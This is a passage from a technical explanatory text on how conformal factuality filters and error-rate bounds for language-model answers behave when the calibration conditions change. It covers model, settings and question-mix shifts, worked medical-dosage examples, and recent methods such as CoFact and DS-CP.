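When exchangeability fails, the error rate can rise or fall. If false claims score higher than they did in calibration, more of them pass the cutoff. If they score lower, the filter does better than the company promised. The proof no longer applies in either case, so only measurement can show whether the error rate has risen or fallen.

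### Calibrating on another model's answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, measured what happens when the calibration answers come from a different model. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers from supplied reference material. They used Mohri and Hashimoto's three tasks: biographies, real search queries and maths problems. Small open models wrote the answers, and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano split them into claims and judged whether each claim was true.

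For each task, the team set the cutoff in two ways. One used 50 examples that GPT-4 had written and Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand. The other used 50 questions from the same pool as the test questions, answered by the same model that wrote the test answers. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of wholly true answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and most seriously on the maths problems.

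The change seemed to matter less for some scorers, which were small models that judge whether the reference material supports a claim. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some of these scorers kept factuality at the target, but they deleted many more true claims. They did worse with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With a third model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, factuality missed its targets mainly on the search queries and the maths problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same generator and scorer that the company will deploy.

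The experiment also changed the grader. Mohri and Hashimoto had counted subjective claims as true, whereas gpt-5-nano was instructed to mark ambiguous claims as false. A stricter grader would lower the measured factuality even if the new model made no more mistakes than GPT-4, so the results combine the effects of both changes. A company that reused an old public calibration set would have the same problem.

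Changing the grader alone can alter many labels. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label the same 200 claims from biographies. The students agreed on 73% of them, so replacing one student with the other would have changed 27% of the labels. Each student agreed with gpt-5-nano on about 77%. Changing a single label can move a question's safe threshold a long way if the claim has a high score.

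### Adding plausible false claims

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter on a kind of false claim absent from the calibration data. They had a language model rewrite true claims as plausible false ones, then asked it whether it might have produced each one itself. If the answer was no, the model had to try again. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with these false ones and left the calibration answers unchanged.

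Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose, on all three tasks and for all three scoring models. On maths problems it fell quickly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number is enough to make a step false. Setting a very high target recovered some factuality, but the filter then deleted many more true claims.

The drop may be so steep because the filter has to catch every false claim in an answer. In an answer with eight true claims, a 25% replacement rate introduces two false ones. If the filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it catches both only 64% of the time.

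A company that expects such claims could include some in its calibration answers too. Chen and colleagues tried this with a 25% share in the test answers. With only 10% in the calibration answers, factuality remained far below the target. Raising that share to 25% brought factuality back to the target, and 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. Matching the shares makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable again, so the proof applies.

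But the filter then removes every claim from more answers. In the earlier calibration answer with a safe threshold of 0.55, one of the true claims scored 0.85. If a plausible false claim replaces it and gets the same score, the safe threshold rises to 0.85. When this happens to enough calibration answers, the cutoff also rises. If it rises from 0.64 to 0.85, the user who asked about the medicine no longer sees the warning about grapefruit juice. Another user, whose answer has no claim scoring above 0.80, receives nothing, even if every claim was true.

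In the experiments, the share of answers with any claims left fell substantially, most steeply on maths problems. Empty answers count as true, so they account for part of the recovered factuality. A company would also have to guess the right share of false claims in advance.

This is a harsher test than most services would face, because the false claims had passed a plausibility check and replaced up to half of the true ones. It may be closer to a case where someone plants false statements in the documents an assistant reads.

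### Changing the settings of the same model

Engineers often change how a model runs without retraining it. *Quantisation* stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of next word is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and it picks others more often as the temperature rises.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on four benchmarks under twelve settings (three levels of precision at each of four temperatures). For each question, a conformal method listed the options that might be right, aiming to include the right one 90% of the time. They fixed the deployed system at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, then calibrated it under each of the twelve settings. The table shows how often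 the list contained the right option, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Calibrated under the deployed setting | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst other setting for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
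| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the lowest figure of any single model on MMLU-Pro, at 44.3%. The questions, the trained model and the right answers were the same throughout.

Temperature probably explains much of the drop. At a high temperature, the model spreads its probability widely across the options. Suppose the right option then gets at least 7% in nine questions out of ten. Calibration produces the rule "list every option with at least 7%". At a temperature of 0.5, the same model puts most of its probability on one option. When that option is wrong, the right one often gets less than 7% and drops off the list. The list lengths on MMLU-Pro fit this explanation, averaging 7.1 options with matched calibration and 4.0 with mismatched calibration. But these averages can't separate the effect of temperature from that of precision,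 because the other eleven settings differ in both.

Mismatched calibration can also raise the success rate. On DBPedia-14, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 94.6% in the deployed setting above. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the four-bit precision but averaged over all four deployment temperatures, the same model's success rate was 56.7% with mismatched calibration and 22.0% with the worst calibration setting.

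All four benchmarks are multiple-choice or classification tasks, so we can only infer that conformal factuality would suffer the same way on open-ended answers. The inference is plausible, at least for frequency scoring. At a low temperature, the extra answers would mostly repeat the first one, so a false claim in the first answer would tend to appear in all of them and get a high score. A cutoff the company set at a higher temperature could then let the claim through.

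A company that runs its own model can prevent this failure by recalibrating whenever it changes a setting. Or it can calibrate under every setting it might use and apply the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this second method preserves the guarantee in each of those settings, although it often makes the lists longer.

### Asking the same question in other words

Rewording a test can change which questions a model gets wrong while the total number of errors stays almost the same. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this *prompt multiplicity*. They gave many versions of eight multiple-choice tests to 16 older open models, the newest from the Llama 3 family.

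Med-HALT, a test of medical questions, was run with the options for each question in 20 different orders. Llama2-13B-Chat chose the right option 34.8% of the time, and its score had a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across the orders. Yet it changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored almost the same, 34.6%, but changed its answer on only 31.0% of the questions.

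Rewording had a similar effect. On Wiki-FACTOR, a test built from Wikipedia, an automatic paraphraser produced ten versions of each text, and Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 42.3% of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues did not check that every paraphrase kept its meaning, so some of those changes may have been justified. The 42.3% also includes every question for which even one version produced a different answer, so the answers to two randomly chosen versions would differ less often.

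An auditor who wants only the average error rate can be somewhat reassured by the steady scores. But if she gives the company the 15 dosage questions that its assistant got wrong, and the company corrects those answers, other wordings of the same questions may still produce errors. Steady scores are also weaker evidence for conformal factuality, which requires the distribution of safe thresholds to stay the same. Two sets of answers can have the same error rate even if the false claims in one receive much higher confidence scores.

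Looking up documents can add to the instability. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models passages from Wikipedia, the number of wrong answers fell, but some errors that had been the same for every wording now varied from one wording to another. Rewording a question could change which passage the system retrieved, and this happened more often on questions with unstable answers.

### What an auditor can detect without labels

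Grading answers is expensive, but an auditor can check several of the conditions in the first table without it. Comparing the topics, length and language of new questions with those in the calibration set may reveal a change in what users ask or how they phrase it. The company's records should show any change to the model, settings, splitter or scorer. If she doesn't trust the records, she can run the calibration questions again and compare the new claims and scores with the old ones.

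She can also track how often the filter empties an answer. Suppose it emptied 25 of 500 calibration answers and now empties 60 of 500 new ones. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large if the questions were exchangeable.

A tester may even be able to infer from the model's outputs which settings are in use. Doula and Mühlhäuser counted how many options each of their twelve thresholds would put on the list for a question, and trained a simple classifier to infer the setting from those counts. Their method then uses the most cautious threshold among the settings that seem plausible. It reached the 90% target in nearly all of their tests with four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, but its lists sometimes included almost every option. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the lists for Qwen2.5-3B contained 4.96 options on average.

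A warning from unlabelled data doesn't show whether the error rate has gone up or down. The 94.6% and 56.7% for Qwen2.5-7B both came from changes in the scores, and an auditor would need labels to tell the two cases apart.

Some failures of exchangeability cannot be detected from unlabelled data. When a health agency lowers a maximum dose, users' questions, the assistant's answers and the scores may all stay the same, while the truth of the claim changes. A switch to a stricter grader is also undetectable, because grading affects only the labels. A new model could also make new mistakes that receive the same scores as the old ones.

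Labels are still needed even with automatic detectors of false answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested four basic detectors, which use signals such as the probability the model assigns to its answer. For each of three benchmarks, they compared each detector's average scores across the 16 models. The scores differed significantly (at the 5% level) between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six. More advanced detectors may do better, and averaging may understate what these four can do.

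A model can also give a dangerous answer consistently. One Med-HALT question concerned a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. A detector that relies on signs of uncertainty would probably miss this error.

To find such errors, the auditor has to grade fresh answers. Suppose the target is for 90% of filtered answers to be wholly true. She grades 100 filtered answers drawn at random from current use and raises an alarm if 16 or more contain a false claim. If the rate is still 90%, she has a 4% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 80%, she will raise an alarm 87% of the time, but if it has fallen to 85%, she will do so only 43% of the time. An alarm could also occur just because the company began with an unlucky calibration set.

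A random sample of 100 answers would include few about any one medicine, so it is a poor way to find the effects of a change in that medicine's guidance. She would do better to list the medicines whose guidance has changed since calibration and regrade the answers about them.

### When a violation costs little

The company could object that no service meets these conditions exactly and that mild violations rarely matter. The arithmetic supports this when few questions are affected. If 2% of questions start to come from a new source and nothing else changes, the filter keeps its 90.2% rate on the other 98%, so even if it failed on every new question, 88.4% of all answers would still be wholly true.

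Some violations in these studies made little difference. On MobileActions, Phi-3-mini had a success rate of 90.4% with matched calibration and 90.6% in the worst mismatched setting. Mistral-7B's rates were 89.9% and 89.7%. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged the CommonsenseQA results over the four deployment temperatures, seven of the eight models reached 90% despite mismatched calibration.

But some results on the same benchmarks were much worse. With the worst calibration settings, Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on MobileActions was 68.2%, again averaged over the four deployment temperatures. On CommonsenseQA, all eight models fell below the target with the worst settings.

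The company also has to know that a violation is mild before it can rely on this defence. An engineer can change the temperature in a moment, but how easy a change is to make doesn't indicate how much it affects the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts which changes do harm, and they offer no theory that does. The company would have to test its own system after each change, which for written answers means grading some of them again.

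## Bounds on the error rate when the questions change

Grading new answers after every change is expensive, so the company might prefer to calculate how much the error rate could have risen. Several bounds give a ceiling on the error rate in deployment, based on the error rate on the test and an assumption about how far the deployment questions differ from the tested ones.

Most of these bounds assume *covariate shift*. This means that users ask a different mix of questions, but the chance of a false answer to any given question stays the same. If P(q) is the share of question q in the test distribution, Q(q) its share in deployment, and e(q) the chance of a false answer to it, then

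test error rate e = Σ P(q) × e(q), and deployment error rate = Σ Q(q) × e(q).

Only the shares differ between the two sums.

How plausible this assumption is depends on what counts as the same question. If only identically worded questions are the same, the assumption holds almost automatically for an unchanged assistant in an unchanged world, but most wordings are too rare to tally. Broad kinds of question are easy to tally, but it is much more doubtful that the error rate within each kind is the same in use as in the test.

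Suppose that 80% of the questions in the adult dosage pool concern common medicines and 20% concern rare ones. In service, users ask only about adult doses, but 60% of their questions concern common medicines and 40% concern rare ones. Within each kind, the mix of questions is the same as in the pool.

### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this example, the event is "the question concerns a rare medicine". Its probability is 20% in the pool and 40% in deployment, so TV is 20%. The bound is

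deployment error rate ≤ e + TV.

Turning one population into the other requires replacing a fifth of the questions. At worst, the assistant answers all the removed questions correctly and all their replacements falsely, which adds 20 percentage points to the error rate. With the auditor's upper bound of 4.6% for e, the error rate on the new population is at most 24.6%.

This bound holds even if users ask about things the test never covered, such as tenancy law, although the earlier bound with an untested share is then slightly lower. TV is hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. Two samples of 500 freely worded questions may have no question in common, even if both came from the same population. Sorting the questions into kinds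 lets us calculate a distance from the counts but hides differences within a kind, so the result is only a lower limit on TV.

### Using the density ratio

The auditor can get lower ceilings from the *density ratio*, r(q) = Q(q)/P(q), which is how many times more common a question is in deployment than in the test. In the example, it is 2 for rare medicines and 0.75 for common ones. The *chi-square divergence* measures how far the ratio typically is from 1:

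χ² = Σ P(q) × (r(q) − 1)² = 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25.

The increase in the error rate equals Σ P(q) × (r(q) − 1) × (e(q) − e). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of χ² times the variance of e(q), and that variance is at most e(1 − e). Therefore

deployment error rate ≤ e + √(χ² × e(1 − e)).

If e is exactly 3%, the ceiling is about 11.5%. Reaching it would require every question the assistant gets wrong to become 3.8 times as common. Under the TV bound, they could become 7.7 times as common.

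A simpler assumption is a cap Γ on the density ratio, meaning that no question is more than Γ times as common in deployment as in the test. Since the deployment error rate is Σ P(q) × r(q) × e(q), it follows that

deployment error rate ≤ Γ × e.

With Γ = 2, an error rate of 3% can rise to 6% at most. It would reach 6% if all the errors concerned rare medicines. The assistant would then be wrong on 15% of the questions about rare medicines, and if these made up 40% of the new questions, its overall error rate would be 40% of 15%, or 6%.

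| Limit on the shift | Ceiling if e is exactly 3% | Ceiling using the 4.6% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| TV = 20% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| χ² = 0.25 | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Γ = 2 | 6.0% | 9.2% |

A cap on the density ratio is the strongest of these assumptions. A cap of Γ implies that χ² is at most Γ − 1, but a small χ² still allows a few questions to become far more common. Suppose questions about one medicine make up 1 in 10,000 of the pool and become 50 times as common. The cap would have to be 50, which makes the bound useless. But χ² is only 0.24, which gives a ceiling of about 15%, and TV is about half a percentage point, which gives a ceiling of 5.1%. The auditor can use whichever limit gives the lowest ceiling, if she has grounds for assuming it.

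If she knows the density ratio for each kind of question, she can estimate the new error rate directly by weighting each error by its ratio, as in importance sampling. Suppose her 500 questions included 400 about common medicines, with seven errors, and 100 about rare ones, with eight errors. With density ratios of 0.75 for common medicines and 2 for rare ones, the estimate is (7 × 0.75 + 8 × 2)/500, or 4.25%. The standard error rises from 0.76 to about 1.15 percentage points, because the estimate depends heavily on the 100 questions about rare medicines.

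The ceilings in the table all stop holding if the assistant answers the same questions less accurately, or if the right answers change. If a health agency revised its guidance and made the assistant's answers to 2% of users' questions false, the error rate could rise by another two percentage points.

### Replacing total variation with a measurable distance

Ben-David and colleagues wanted a bound based on a distance that can be measured using unlabelled data. They studied classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used for another user. A program that judges whether a stated dose is right would also be a classifier of this kind.

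Their first bound adds two terms to the error rate in the old domain. One is twice the TV, which makes it looser than the bound above. The other measures how often the right answers differ between the two domains, so this bound doesn't assume covariate shift. Their main bound replaces TV:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + D/2 + S + λ.

- The old error rate is the classifier's error rate in the domain where labels are available.
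- D compares the domains using pairs of classifiers from a chosen class. For each pair, it takes the difference between how often they disagree in one domain and in the other. D is twice the largest difference found in the samples.
- S allows for sampling error in D. It equals 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled questions from each domain, d measures the flexibility of the class, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.
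- λ is the lowest combined error rate, old domain plus new, that any single classifier in the class could achieve.

A tester can approximate D by training a classifier to tell which domain a question came from. If the classifier does little better than guessing, D is probably small. But S is large even for simple classifiers. When d = 10 and δ = 5%, S adds about 57 percentage points to the bound with 10,000 questions from each domain and about seven with a million.

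The last term, λ, depends on the right answers in the new domain. Suppose the old domain is adult doses and the new one is children's doses. A simple rule might relate the two, so that one classifier can get both right, or there might be no such rule, and every classifier in the class does badly on one or the other. The unlabelled questions could be identical in both cases, so no number of them can show which is true.

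The tester could make λ small by choosing a very flexible class, in which some classifier probably does well on both sets of questions. But a larger class contains more pairs of classifiers that disagree, so D and S grow. For anything as flexible as a language model, the bound is unlikely to give a useful ceiling on the error rate. Ben-David and colleagues present it as a relative bound, which shows when learning from one domain should help in another.

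### Weighting the calibration questions

Conformal factuality can also correct for a changed mix of questions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and colleagues, weights each calibration question by its density ratio, so questions that have become more common in service count for more in setting the cutoff. The new question also gets a weight, but its safe threshold is unknown, so the method treats that threshold as infinite. The cutoff is the lowest value for which the questions with safe thresholds at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight.

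Suppose that the company's 50 calibration questions include 40 about common medicines, each with weight 0.75, and ten about rare ones, each with weight 2. Their total weight is 50. The five highest safe thresholds are again 0.64, 0.69, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90, and the last three belong to questions about rare medicines. A user then asks about a rare medicine, which brings the total weight to 52. At most 10% of this, or 5.2, may lie above the cutoff. The new question and the threshold at 0.90 each count for 2. Adding the threshold at 0.81 would bring the sum to 6, which is over the limit, so the cutoff is 0.81. It would be 0.73 for a question about a common medicine, and it was 0.64 without weighting.

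If the density ratio is exactly right, covariate shift holds, and the draws are independent, the filtered answer is entirely true with probability at least 90%, averaged over the new mix of questions.

Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ r)² / Σ r²,

where the sums run over the calibration questions. In the example, this is 2,500/62.5, so the 50 questions are worth 40. For larger samples it is roughly n/(1 + χ²). If rare medicines made up 5% of the pool and 90% of users' questions, their density ratio would be 18, and 500 calibration questions would be worth only about 31.

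A large density ratio can also make the filter delete everything. If the calibration weights add up to 50 and the new question's weight is above about 5.6, that question makes up more than 10% of the combined total, so the cutoff is infinite.

The density ratio involves division by zero for questions that could not have appeared in the test. *JAWS* (2022) requires the deployment distribution to be "absolutely continuous" with respect to the calibration distribution, which means that any kind of question users ask must have had some chance of being in the calibration set. Weighting therefore cannot extend a filter calibrated on questions about adult doses to a tenant's question.

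### Bounding the loss without knowing the shift

If the company doesn't know the density ratio, or the right answers may have changed too, a bound still applies to an ordinary unweighted filter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the filter's success rate can fall by no more than the TV between the old and new distributions. A TV of five points would lower a 90% guarantee to 85%. The bound also covers changed answers if the TV is measured over questions together with their right answers, but that TV is even harder to estimate.

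*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Barber, Candès and colleagues, refines this by letting the company give less weight to calibration questions that it trusts less. It must choose the weights in advance, each between 0 and 1. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the result, the success rate is at least

1 − α − Σ wᵢ × TVᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration question i. TVᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence would change if question i and the new question swapped places. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes anything and the loss is zero.

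Suppose the company has 50 recent calibration questions with TVᵢ of 1% and 50 older ones with TVᵢ of 10%. With equal weights, the guarantee falls 5.4 points, from 90% to 84.6%. If the older questions get a weight of 0.1, the guarantee is 88.2%, but the 100 questions are then only as informative as about 60 equally weighted ones.

In practice the company would not know these distances, because they depend on the right answers to questions that nobody has graded. It could still run the method, since the formula for the cutoff uses only the weights, but it could not say how large the loss is.

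### Planning for the worst shift within a limit

Cauchois and co-authors proposed a more cautious approach, *robust calibration*. The company chooses a distance and sets its cutoff for the worst population within that distance of the calibration population. Statisticians call this set of populations a ball. The earlier bounds show how strict the cutoff has to be. Suppose the company wants no more than 10% of answers in service to contain a false claim. If the density ratio is at most 2, it has to aim for 5% on the calibration population. The table applies each limit to the earlier medicine answer, which has five claims, using 50 calibration questions.

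| Allowed shift | Target on the calibration population | Cutoff | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.64 | Dose, swallow whole, avoid grapefruit juice |
| Γ = 2 | 95% | 0.81 | Dose, swallow whole |
| χ² = 0.25 | 97.6% | 0.90 | Dose |
| TV = 20% | Impossible | Infinite | None |

The last row is impossible because a shift of 20 points could by itself cause more errors than the 10% the company allows. Robust calibration needs only a limit on the shift, not an estimate of the density ratio for each question. But it deletes claims that would have been safe under the shift that actually occurred.

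The company can apply the limit to the distribution of safe thresholds instead of the questions. The guarantee then covers changes in the assistant's answers or in the facts, if those changes move the thresholds no further than the limit allows.

### CoFact

Users' questions may keep changing, so a density ratio that the company estimated last month may already be wrong. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the estimate with each new question and needs no labels after the initial calibration.

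Their system, also called CoFact, represents each question and answer as a list of numerical features. It runs several estimators of the density ratio side by side, which restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 questions and so on, in powers of two. Those that restart often can adapt to a sudden change, while the others learn from more data. CoFact averages their estimates, giving more weight to the estimators that have done well so far, and uses the result to weight the calibration thresholds as described above.

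Hu and colleagues simulated changes in the mix on two sets of GPT-3.5-Turbo answers, one to medical questions and one of biographies. The changes were gradual, wave-like, abrupt at regular intervals, or random. Each run had 2,000 steps and a target of 90%. The ranges below cover all four patterns.

| Answers | Method | Wholly true | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | One cutoff | 80.8–82.8% | 91% |
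| Medical | Cutoff that depends on the question | 93.7–94.9% | 36–40% |
| Medical | CoFact | 89.4–90.0% | 71–72% |
| Biographies | One cutoff | 87.5–88.4% | 78% |
| Biographies | Cutoff that depends on the question | 71.6–72.6% | 91% |
| Biographies | CoFact | 89.5–89.7% | 75% |

Cherian and colleagues' method uses a cutoff that depends on the question. This cutoff was too strict on the medical questions and far too lenient on the biographies.

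The success rate depends heavily on estimating the ratio well. Hu and colleagues gave the weighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues all the test questions in advance, so that it could fit one fixed ratio. On medical questions its success rate was still only 85–86%, even when the shift was constant and a fixed ratio should have been enough. CoFact reached 90% in that case, but kept 71% of the claims, compared with 86% for the weighting method. CoFact's higher success rate is probably not just a result of being too strict, because a method that learns the correct labels after every answer kept a similar 72–75% of the claims at its most lenient setting and reached about 88%.

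Another CoFact experiment used 1,450 real ChatGPT prompts, the earlier half for calibration and the later half for testing. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about step 150, while the single cutoff stayed below the target. This test is more realistic than the simulations, but it included only prompts that a language model judged answerable from Wikipedia, and a language model also labelled the claims.

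The theorem behind CoFact limits the gap between the target and the error rate averaged over all T rounds. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

max{(V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T} + 1/√n,

where n is the number of calibration questions and V adds up how much the mix changes from each round to the next. The proof in the paper's appendix, however, reaches only (V/T)^(1/3), which is a weaker result. If V/T is 0.001, the stated term is 0.01 and the proven one is 0.1. Either version shrinks to zero if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the mix keeps moving by the same amount each round, neither does. The hidden constants also mean that a company can't use the formula to calculate a ceiling.

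The theorem requires the truth of the claims, given the full text of the question and answer, to have the same distribution as in calibration. This condition is mild because only a change in the facts or the grading would break it. The theorem also requires the density ratio to stay below a finite limit and its logarithm to be linear in the features, along with some technical conditions on the estimator. Nobody can confirm the linear form for real users. The simulated shifts were exponential functions of other features, such as answer length, which probably made them easier to track.

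Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold over shorter periods. A company could meet its target over a year even if its answers were worse than promised every December.

### Weighting by similarity of meaning

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, present a method, DS-CP, for a company that has a batch of unlabelled questions from the new domain. It works in four steps:

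1. A small language model turns each question into 384 numbers, chosen so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A classifier learns to tell calibration questions from new ones. If it gives a calibration question a probability p of being new, the estimated density ratio is p/(1 − p), adjusted for the sizes of the two sets.
3. Each calibration question gets its estimated ratio as a weight. Instead of the new question's own weight, the method uses the largest weight in the calibration set.
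4. It computes one cutoff from these weights and uses it for the whole batch.

The substitution in the third step stops one unusual question from making the cutoff infinite. The cutoff can still be infinite when the calibration set contains little relevant information. With a 90% target, this always happens if the effective sample size falls below nine.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as Barber and Candès's, but with weights that can depend on the questions. To quantify the loss, they assume that scores are independent given the questions' numerical representations, and that questions with similar representations have similar score distributions. If moving one unit in the representation space changes the score distribution by at most L in total variation (TV), the loss is at most 2L times the weighted average distance between the calibration questions and the new one. With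 L = 0.1 and an average distance of 0.3, a 90% guarantee would become 84%.

The company cannot learn L from unlabelled questions. Questions about adult and child doses may have nearly the same representation but very different scores. For tenancy questions, DS-CP might produce a finite cutoff where exact weighting would delete every claim. The theorem would still be true, but the loss could be so large that the bound on the error rate would be useless.

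Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 17 subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, aiming to list options that include the right one 90% of the time. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. DS-CP raised the median success rate for every model and helped most where the standard method had done worst, but its lists were somewhat longer and some pairs still fell short. The paper shows these results in graphs without exact figures. It leaves open-ended answers to future work because they need different scores.

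### What each bound requires

The company can often show that an assumption is false but rarely that it is true. For example, a cap of 2 is wrong if the company's logs contain three times as many questions about rare medicines as the pool did. If they contain only twice as many, the cap may still be wrong for one medicine within the group.

| Method | What the company must know or assume | Can data check it? | What happens if it is false |
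|---|---|---|---|
| TV bound | A limit on TV; covariate shift | Counts by kind can refute the limit but not confirm it | The error rate can exceed the ceiling |
| Chi-square bound | A limit on χ²; covariate shift | As above | As above, and a new kind of question makes χ² infinite |
| Density-ratio cap | Γ; covariate shift | As above | As above, and no finite Γ covers a new kind of question |
| Bound of Ben-David and colleagues | λ | Only with labels from the new domain | The ceiling is too low by the amount that λ is understated |
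| Weighted conformal | The density ratio for each question; covariate shift | Partly, for the ratio; covariate shift needs new labels | The filter can miss its target |
| Fixed weights | The effect of each swap | Only with new labels | The filter still runs, but the loss is larger than the company believes |
| Robust calibration | A limit on the shift | New labels can test a limit on safe thresholds | The filter can miss its target if the shift is larger |
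| CoFact | A stable link between text and truth; a ratio of the assumed form | Partly; the link needs new labels | The average error rate need not approach the target |
| DS-CP | Similar questions have similar scores | Only with new labels | The loss can be large |

A company could also look at how often such methods have failed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen, and instead reports how often errors exceeded a target under such shifts. The models studied choose from a list of options and can decline to answer, and the target was at most 10% errors among the answers given. Across 27 tests under shift, the paper's best rule exceeded the target in three to five, and conformal prediction sets exceeded it in nine to fourteen. These counts describe only the shifts tested and don't limit the error rate under another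 shift.

### Trying different caps

Even if nobody can confirm a cap on the density ratio, the auditor can calculate the error-rate ceiling for several caps and report how it changes, which statisticians call a *sensitivity analysis*. With her upper bound of 4.6%, the ceiling is 6.9% if the cap Γ is 1.5, 9.2% if it is 2 and 22.9% if it is 5. If Γ is above about 22, the ceiling exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

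The most useful figure to publish is the tipping point, the largest cap Γ at which a claim about the error rate still holds. A claim that the rate is below 10% holds for caps up to about 2.18, while a claim that it is below 5% holds only up to 1.09. Publishing the tipping point lets readers judge whether the mix of questions could have changed that much, and makes it harder for the company to pick a cap that gives the answer it wants.

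The auditor can make this judgement easier by looking at the false answers. The deployment error rate equals the test error rate multiplied by the average density ratio of the questions that produced errors, so it doesn't matter if questions the model answers correctly become ten times as common. In the earlier example, seven of her 15 errors concerned common medicines and eight concerned rare ones, for an average ratio of 1.42. A pharmacist could judge whether users are likely to ask those 15 questions more often than they appear in the pool. Fifteen errors are a small sample, though, and the audit may have missed a type of mistake that becomes common in deployment.

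The analysis also has to include questions of a kind that the pool lacks, all of which the model might get wrong. If these make up 1% of users' questions, and a cap of 2 holds for the rest, the ceiling is 0.99 × 9.2% + 1%, or about 10.1%. The company could then no longer claim an error rate below 10%.

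## Whether truthfulness in one domain predicts truthfulness in another

The bounds for a changed mix of questions say little about subjects that the test left out. The company could still argue that its assistant is a truthful one in general, so that a good result on adult doses is evidence about tenancy law. This argument could rest on any of three claims:

- *Level transfer*: the error rate is about the same in both domains, so 3% on doses means about 3% on tenancy law.
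- *Rank transfer*: the models that err least on doses also err least on tenancy law.
- *Threshold transfer*: a cutoff for doubtful claims that the company set on doses works equally well on tenancy law.

If every model erred ten times as often on tenancy law as on drug doses, a test on doses would rank the models correctly for tenancy law but understate their error rates. The ranking is enough for someone choosing between two models, but a certificate requires the error rate to carry over to the new domain, and a filter requires its threshold to carry over.

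### Error rates

The largest differences in error rate come from a small study, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which gave four open models 50 questions from each of three existing tests, for a total of 200 answers per test. The models have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their answers were false 2.5% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The rate was 74% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 93% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

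Cherif treats the three tests as three domains, but they also differ in format and purpose. A model can guess on a multiple-choice test, and TruthfulQA deliberately uses questions that people often get wrong. The labels may be unreliable too, because they come from automatic matching with reference answers. An error rate of 2.5% is surprisingly low for such small models on hard questions, so the matching may have marked some wrong answers as correct. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, considers scores from different tests directly comparable only if the tests are similar enough in what they count as an error, how they score it and which cases they include. These three tests are not similar enough, so the subject matter may account for little of the difference in their scores.

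Tests that keep the same format across domains provide better evidence. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one such test, FactualBench, from a Chinese online encyclopedia. It has 3,462 short questions in 20 domains, and GPT-4 graded the answers of 14 models. Overall accuracy ranged from 39% to 76%. Only about 1% of replies evaded the question, so error rates were roughly 24% to 60%. A single model's accuracy also varied widely across domains. Each domain has 150 to 202 questions, which gives a model's accuracy in that domain a standard error of about four percentage points, so only the larger differences are reliable.

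However, the models tended to have low accuracy in the same domains. No domain was among the best five for one model and the worst five for another. If the domains were ranked separately at random for each model, a given domain would avoid such a split only about 4% of the time, and all 20 would practically never do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes, the different types of knowledge that domains require and their uneven coverage in training data. Film and entertainment had the lowest average accuracy, although it supplied 30% of the questions in the full dataset.

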